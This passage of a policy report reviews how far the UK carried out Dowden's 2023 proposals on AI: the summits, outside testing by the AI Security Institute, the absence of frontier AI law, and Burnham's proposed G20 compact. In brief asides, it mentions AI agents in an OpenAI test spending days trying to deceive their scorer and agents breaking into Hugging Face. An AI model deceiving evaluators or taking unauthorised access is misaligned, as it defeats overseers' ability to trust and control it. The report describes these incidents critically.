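So far, AI development has been interrupted only briefly. OpenAI delayed some of its most advanced training after the break-in. Nolan reported that earlier in the summer, the Trump administration's controls had led to two Anthropic models being suspended for several weeks and the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 being delayed. Companies and governments can evidently stop some AI work when they want to. Yet Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer. Dowden's remark was right as a forecast of the next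 three years, but it remains unproved as a claim about every possible future. Governments that accept the broader claim have little reason to help build the tools that might disprove it.

Karpf objected to the idea that any future for AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable. He also did not want Amodei, whose company was winning the race and preparing to go public, to set the pace.

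### The prediction about mathematics

Dowden's hopes for AI were as large as his fears. He told the Assembly that AI could improve or even solve every challenge under discussion there, a claim too vague to check. But he also mentioned the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions in mathematics that each carry a $1 million prize. He predicted that frontier AI would find at least some of the answers to questions like these "on an expedited timetable in our lifetimes".

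It took about three years. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow (De Toffoli and Duede, *After Math*, 2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed (Yates, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, 2026).

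Alpöge wrote the 17-million-line proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Dozens of people compiled it within a day, and several independent checking programs accepted it. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct.

Dowden had also warned the Assembly about AI that "defies our understanding", and the proof fits that description too. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge published no version for people to read because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Mathematicians can still rely on the result, since Lean's checks don't require anyone to follow the argument. Nobody has an equally reliable way to check that an AI agent will stay within its instructions, and the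 agents in OpenAI's test spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer.

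## What did Dowden ask governments to do, and was it done?

Dowden scattered his proposals through the speech and said little about how they would work. He wanted governments to agree on what the extreme risks of AI are, to meet more than once a year, and to have outsiders test the leading models. He also wanted them to write rules while the technology was still developing, and to develop diplomacy that took account of powerful companies. By December 2026, governments had made the most progress on testing, but the UK still had no general law on AI.

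Sunak convened the Bletchley summit, and DSIT housed the Frontier AI Taskforce. Dowden presented these plans to other governments, but the public record does not show him carrying them out.

### Agreeing on the risks

Dowden told the Assembly that the November summit would aim for a common understanding of the most extreme risks and how the world should confront them. He argued that the most important action on AI would be international, and admitted that governments might not yet know where the risks lay or even where to discuss them.

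At the summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. According to DSIT's account in UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the declaration set out an initial shared understanding of frontier AI and committed the signatories to keep working together on the scientific evidence about its risks. It did not limit what anyone could build. DSIT's account does not mention Dowden.

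Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, presented China's signature as a triumph. A week after the summit, she told MPs that sceptics had said China would not attend, sign or continue to collaborate, and that it had done all three (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023). A week was early to judge whether China would continue to collaborate.

Participants at Bletchley considered misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing, a list close to Dowden's own. But they disagreed about which risks should come first, as did British politicians. Greg Clark, the Conservative chairman of the Commons science committee, welcomed the summit but told Donelan that it was vital to deal with the risks of AI already in use. A House of Lords committee later concluded that the government's view of AI safety had become too narrow, according to SCL, a society for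 technology lawyers. The committee wanted more attention to AI's opportunities and to near-term risks to security and society.

The most useful result was probably a scientific report, which the UK commissioned from Yoshua Bengio with advisers from about 30 countries. An interim version came out in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The interim report recorded that experts disagreed about what AI could already do and how it might develop. It gave governments a shared account of the evidence that was more accurate than the "expert consensus" Dowden had described to the Assembly.

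### Meeting more often

Dowden said that breakthroughs were happening daily, so even an annual meeting would not be enough. The later summits took place in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, and in New Delhi in the week of 16 February 2026. The gap between summits grew from less than seven months to about nine and then to a year, which Dowden had said would not be often enough.

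The agreements made at the Seoul summit came closest to what Dowden wanted. In Hansard's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the technology minister Saqib Bhatti told MPs that 16 companies had promised to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their models. They had also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep a risk below an agreed threshold. Governments agreed to work on shared thresholds for dangers such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading human oversight.

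Chris Bryant, replying for Labour, asked what legal force these thresholds would have. He also asked whether companies had kept the promises they made at Bletchley or whether those were "just empty words". Bhatti acknowledged that the agreements were voluntary but didn't answer the question about Bletchley.

The subject of the meetings also changed. The first was the AI Safety Summit, but Paris was the AI Action Summit and New Delhi the AI Impact Summit. In Paris, a little over 15 months after Bletchley, about 60 countries signed the main statement, on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States refused to sign, as did the UK, which had started the summits. The British government, by then Labour, said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Dowden, who had left office seven months earlier, had also stressed security.

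### Testing by outsiders

Dowden told the Assembly that tech companies "must not mark their own homework." He argued that only states could reassure people about the most serious national security threats. He had a point, because intelligence agencies know things about weapons and attackers that software companies do not.

Dowden's example was the Frontier AI Taskforce. It brought together researchers such as Bengio and Paul Christiano, an American specialist in AI alignment, with the head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The Taskforce was learning red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Dowden said the government wanted it to become a permanent institution "with an international offer".

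The first part happened within weeks. Donelan told MPs after Bletchley that the Taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute, with funding for the rest of the decade. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Narayan said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) that it employed more than a hundred technical experts. Its American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

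*Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, and several of them use the institute's free testing software, Inspect. Testing can also do harm, and in July 2026 one of the institute's own tests caused an incident.

The weakness is that access to models depended on companies' cooperation. At Bletchley, companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models, but no law required them to. Matt Rodda, then Labour's spokesman, asked Donelan in the same Commons session what would happen if a company no longer wanted to cooperate. She replied that the agreement was "monumental" and the start of a process, but described no way of enforcing it.

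Something like Rodda's scenario occurred in September 2026, although at a government's request. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. It wanted US systems to be secure before partners saw the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for testing.

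The Trump administration dropped the request in October, The Straits Times reported in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is short but more than long enough for a company to finish testing a model and release it.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported that British ministers had since tabled a new clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let them inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The bill had not passed by the end of November.

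Such a power would help if a company simply did not want to cooperate. It would help less in a repeat of September, because the firms that build most of the leading models are headquartered in the United States or China. A company forced to choose between a British demand and a White House request would probably put the White House first.

Access alone would not stop companies from judging the safety of their own models, either. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments also set their own risk thresholds, with advice from governments, so the developer still decides whether a model the institute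 has examined is safe enough.

### Writing the rules in time

Dowden told the Assembly that governments had usually regulated new technologies after they were developed, but that AI was moving too fast for this. He said guardrails, regulation and governance had to develop "in a parallel process with the technological progress". This was the main point of UKTN's report on the speech, *AI advances risk outpacing regulators, warns deputy PM*.

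His own government took a different approach. Its March 2023 white paper set out general principles, such as safety and fairness, for existing regulators to apply in their own fields. The government planned no law for frontier AI. It had said it expected to require regulators to have regard to the principles, but Clark pointed out that even this modest bill was missing from that November's King's Speech, which listed the government's planned laws. Rodda observed that the speech did include a bill on pedicabs in London.

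Donelan gave two main reasons for not legislating yet. Ministers needed to understand the risks before fixing solutions in law, and a bill would take about a year, while the next models would arrive within six months. She accepted that the UK would have to legislate eventually.

The EU's experience gives Donelan some support. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators then had to add rules for general-purpose models. Large European companies, including Airbus and Heineken, also complained that the rules would put them at a disadvantage (Peltz, 2023, *Britain uses UN speech*). But her argument about speed applies equally to any later year, since there will always be new models on the way. Parliament could also have given the institute a right to test models without deciding in detail what a safe one looks like. Clark worried that other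 countries would set the rules while Britain waited.

Dowden's speech may be consistent with this policy. He praised companies' voluntary commitments and may have counted them, along with testing, as the guardrails he had in mind. If so, the UK did build guardrails in parallel with the technology, but they worked only while the companies agreed to them.

Labour promised to go further. In May 2024 Bryant said a Labour government would require the most powerful AI companies to report before training models above a set level of capability, test the models for safety and keep them secure. Labour won the election that July, but in November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has a Labour chairman and majority, found that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. Other laws do apply, including those on data protection, discrimination and online safety.

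Ministers' reasons have varied. In a Lords debate in June 2026, a peer who wanted regulation said the UK feared impeding growth and pointed to Europe as a warning (Hansard, 2026). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Narayan, the AI minister, told the Labour conference that autumn that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He did not want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

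Breese also quotes John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, who said Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains a model on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the owners, which is different from a ban on training. Even if Narayan were right about copyright, his argument would cover only models built in Britain. Dowden's warnings applied to models built anywhere, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to an American company.

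Narayan made a better case on 12 October, when he said the government would legislate "wherever necessary" but would not rely on law alone. He recalled that early laws to protect children in factories had achieved little because the state could not enforce them, and that in 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate, at first with just four inspectors. The comparison shows why expertise matters, but the Factory Act of 1833 also gave those inspectors the right to enter mills, and the AI Security Institute has no equivalent right.

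Parliament has been pressing for more. Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September about the Hugging Face break-in and asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) described problems with existing legal protections before, during and after the deployment of AI systems.

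The business committee then identified ten gaps. British law gives nobody the power to halt a dangerous model, does not make companies report incidents and does not protect whistleblowers well enough. The committee proposed a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, along with narrower laws against known risks. Its members came from three parties, so the demand for legislation no longer came only from the opposition.

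### A new form of multilateralism

Dowden told the Assembly that technology companies and other non-state actors often had "country-sized influence" in AI, and that this called for "a new form of multilateralism". He did not say what it would look like. At Bletchley and Seoul it meant inviting companies to take part alongside governments and make their own commitments. A treaty between states would not have produced those commitments so quickly. But the companies helped write the commitments by which others would judge them, and the Lords committee thought the risk of regulatory capture, where an industry gains too much influence over its regulators, was "real and growing".

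Dowden addressed all 193 members of the United Nations, but he said Britain would work with "like-minded allies" there and through three smaller groups that did not include China: the G7, the Global Partnership on AI and the OECD. He also said it was important to build testing capacity "in liberal, democratic countries". UN News' *World must pass 'AI stress test', UK Deputy PM says, announcing summit* described the Bletchley meeting as a chance for nations to come together, but 165 UN members did not sign the declaration.

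A small group makes sense for testing, because the testers see unreleased models and learn how to make them do dangerous things, and no government would share that with 192 others. A small group makes less sense for deciding which risks matter, since people everywhere will live with the results. The British government seems to have partly recognised this when it invited China to Bletchley over the objections of some MPs. Donelan argued that no serious discussion of AI could leave out the leading AI nations. But the network of safety institutes that governments announced at Seoul consisted of allies and partners.

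The UN has gone the other way. Peltz reported that in the week of Dowden's speech, Secretary-General António Guterres told the Assembly he would soon appoint an AI advisory board. The board later recommended two permanent bodies, and in August 2025 the Assembly agreed to create them. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, which summarises evidence on non-military AI but does not prescribe policy. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 despite American opposition. The other is a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to every member state, for which the UN planned meetings in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

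These bodies give a say to countries that were not at Bletchley. But they have no access to unreleased models, and no company has promised them anything comparable to the Seoul commitments.

Andy Burnham, who became Prime Minister in 2026, has proposed something in between. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister, that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The G20 is much smaller than the UN, but both the United States and China belong to it. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

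- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Much of this resembles what Dowden asked for in 2023, but Burnham was more specific about incidents and inspection. In the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the Prime Minister suggested that independent experts might work inside the labs. He also offered the AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries, which is the "international offer" Dowden had mentioned, and credited Sunak with founding the institute.

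Burnham had also consulted the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before the hearing, and said some people in the industry had told him that governments needed to intervene. Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs the business committee, asked whether the labs would accept his principles in practice. Byrne said Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator had published about its work.

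The Compact does not exist yet. Burnham hopes the G20 will sign it at a summit in November 2027, but the G20 works by consensus, so any member can block it. In September 2026 President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that the United States already had one.
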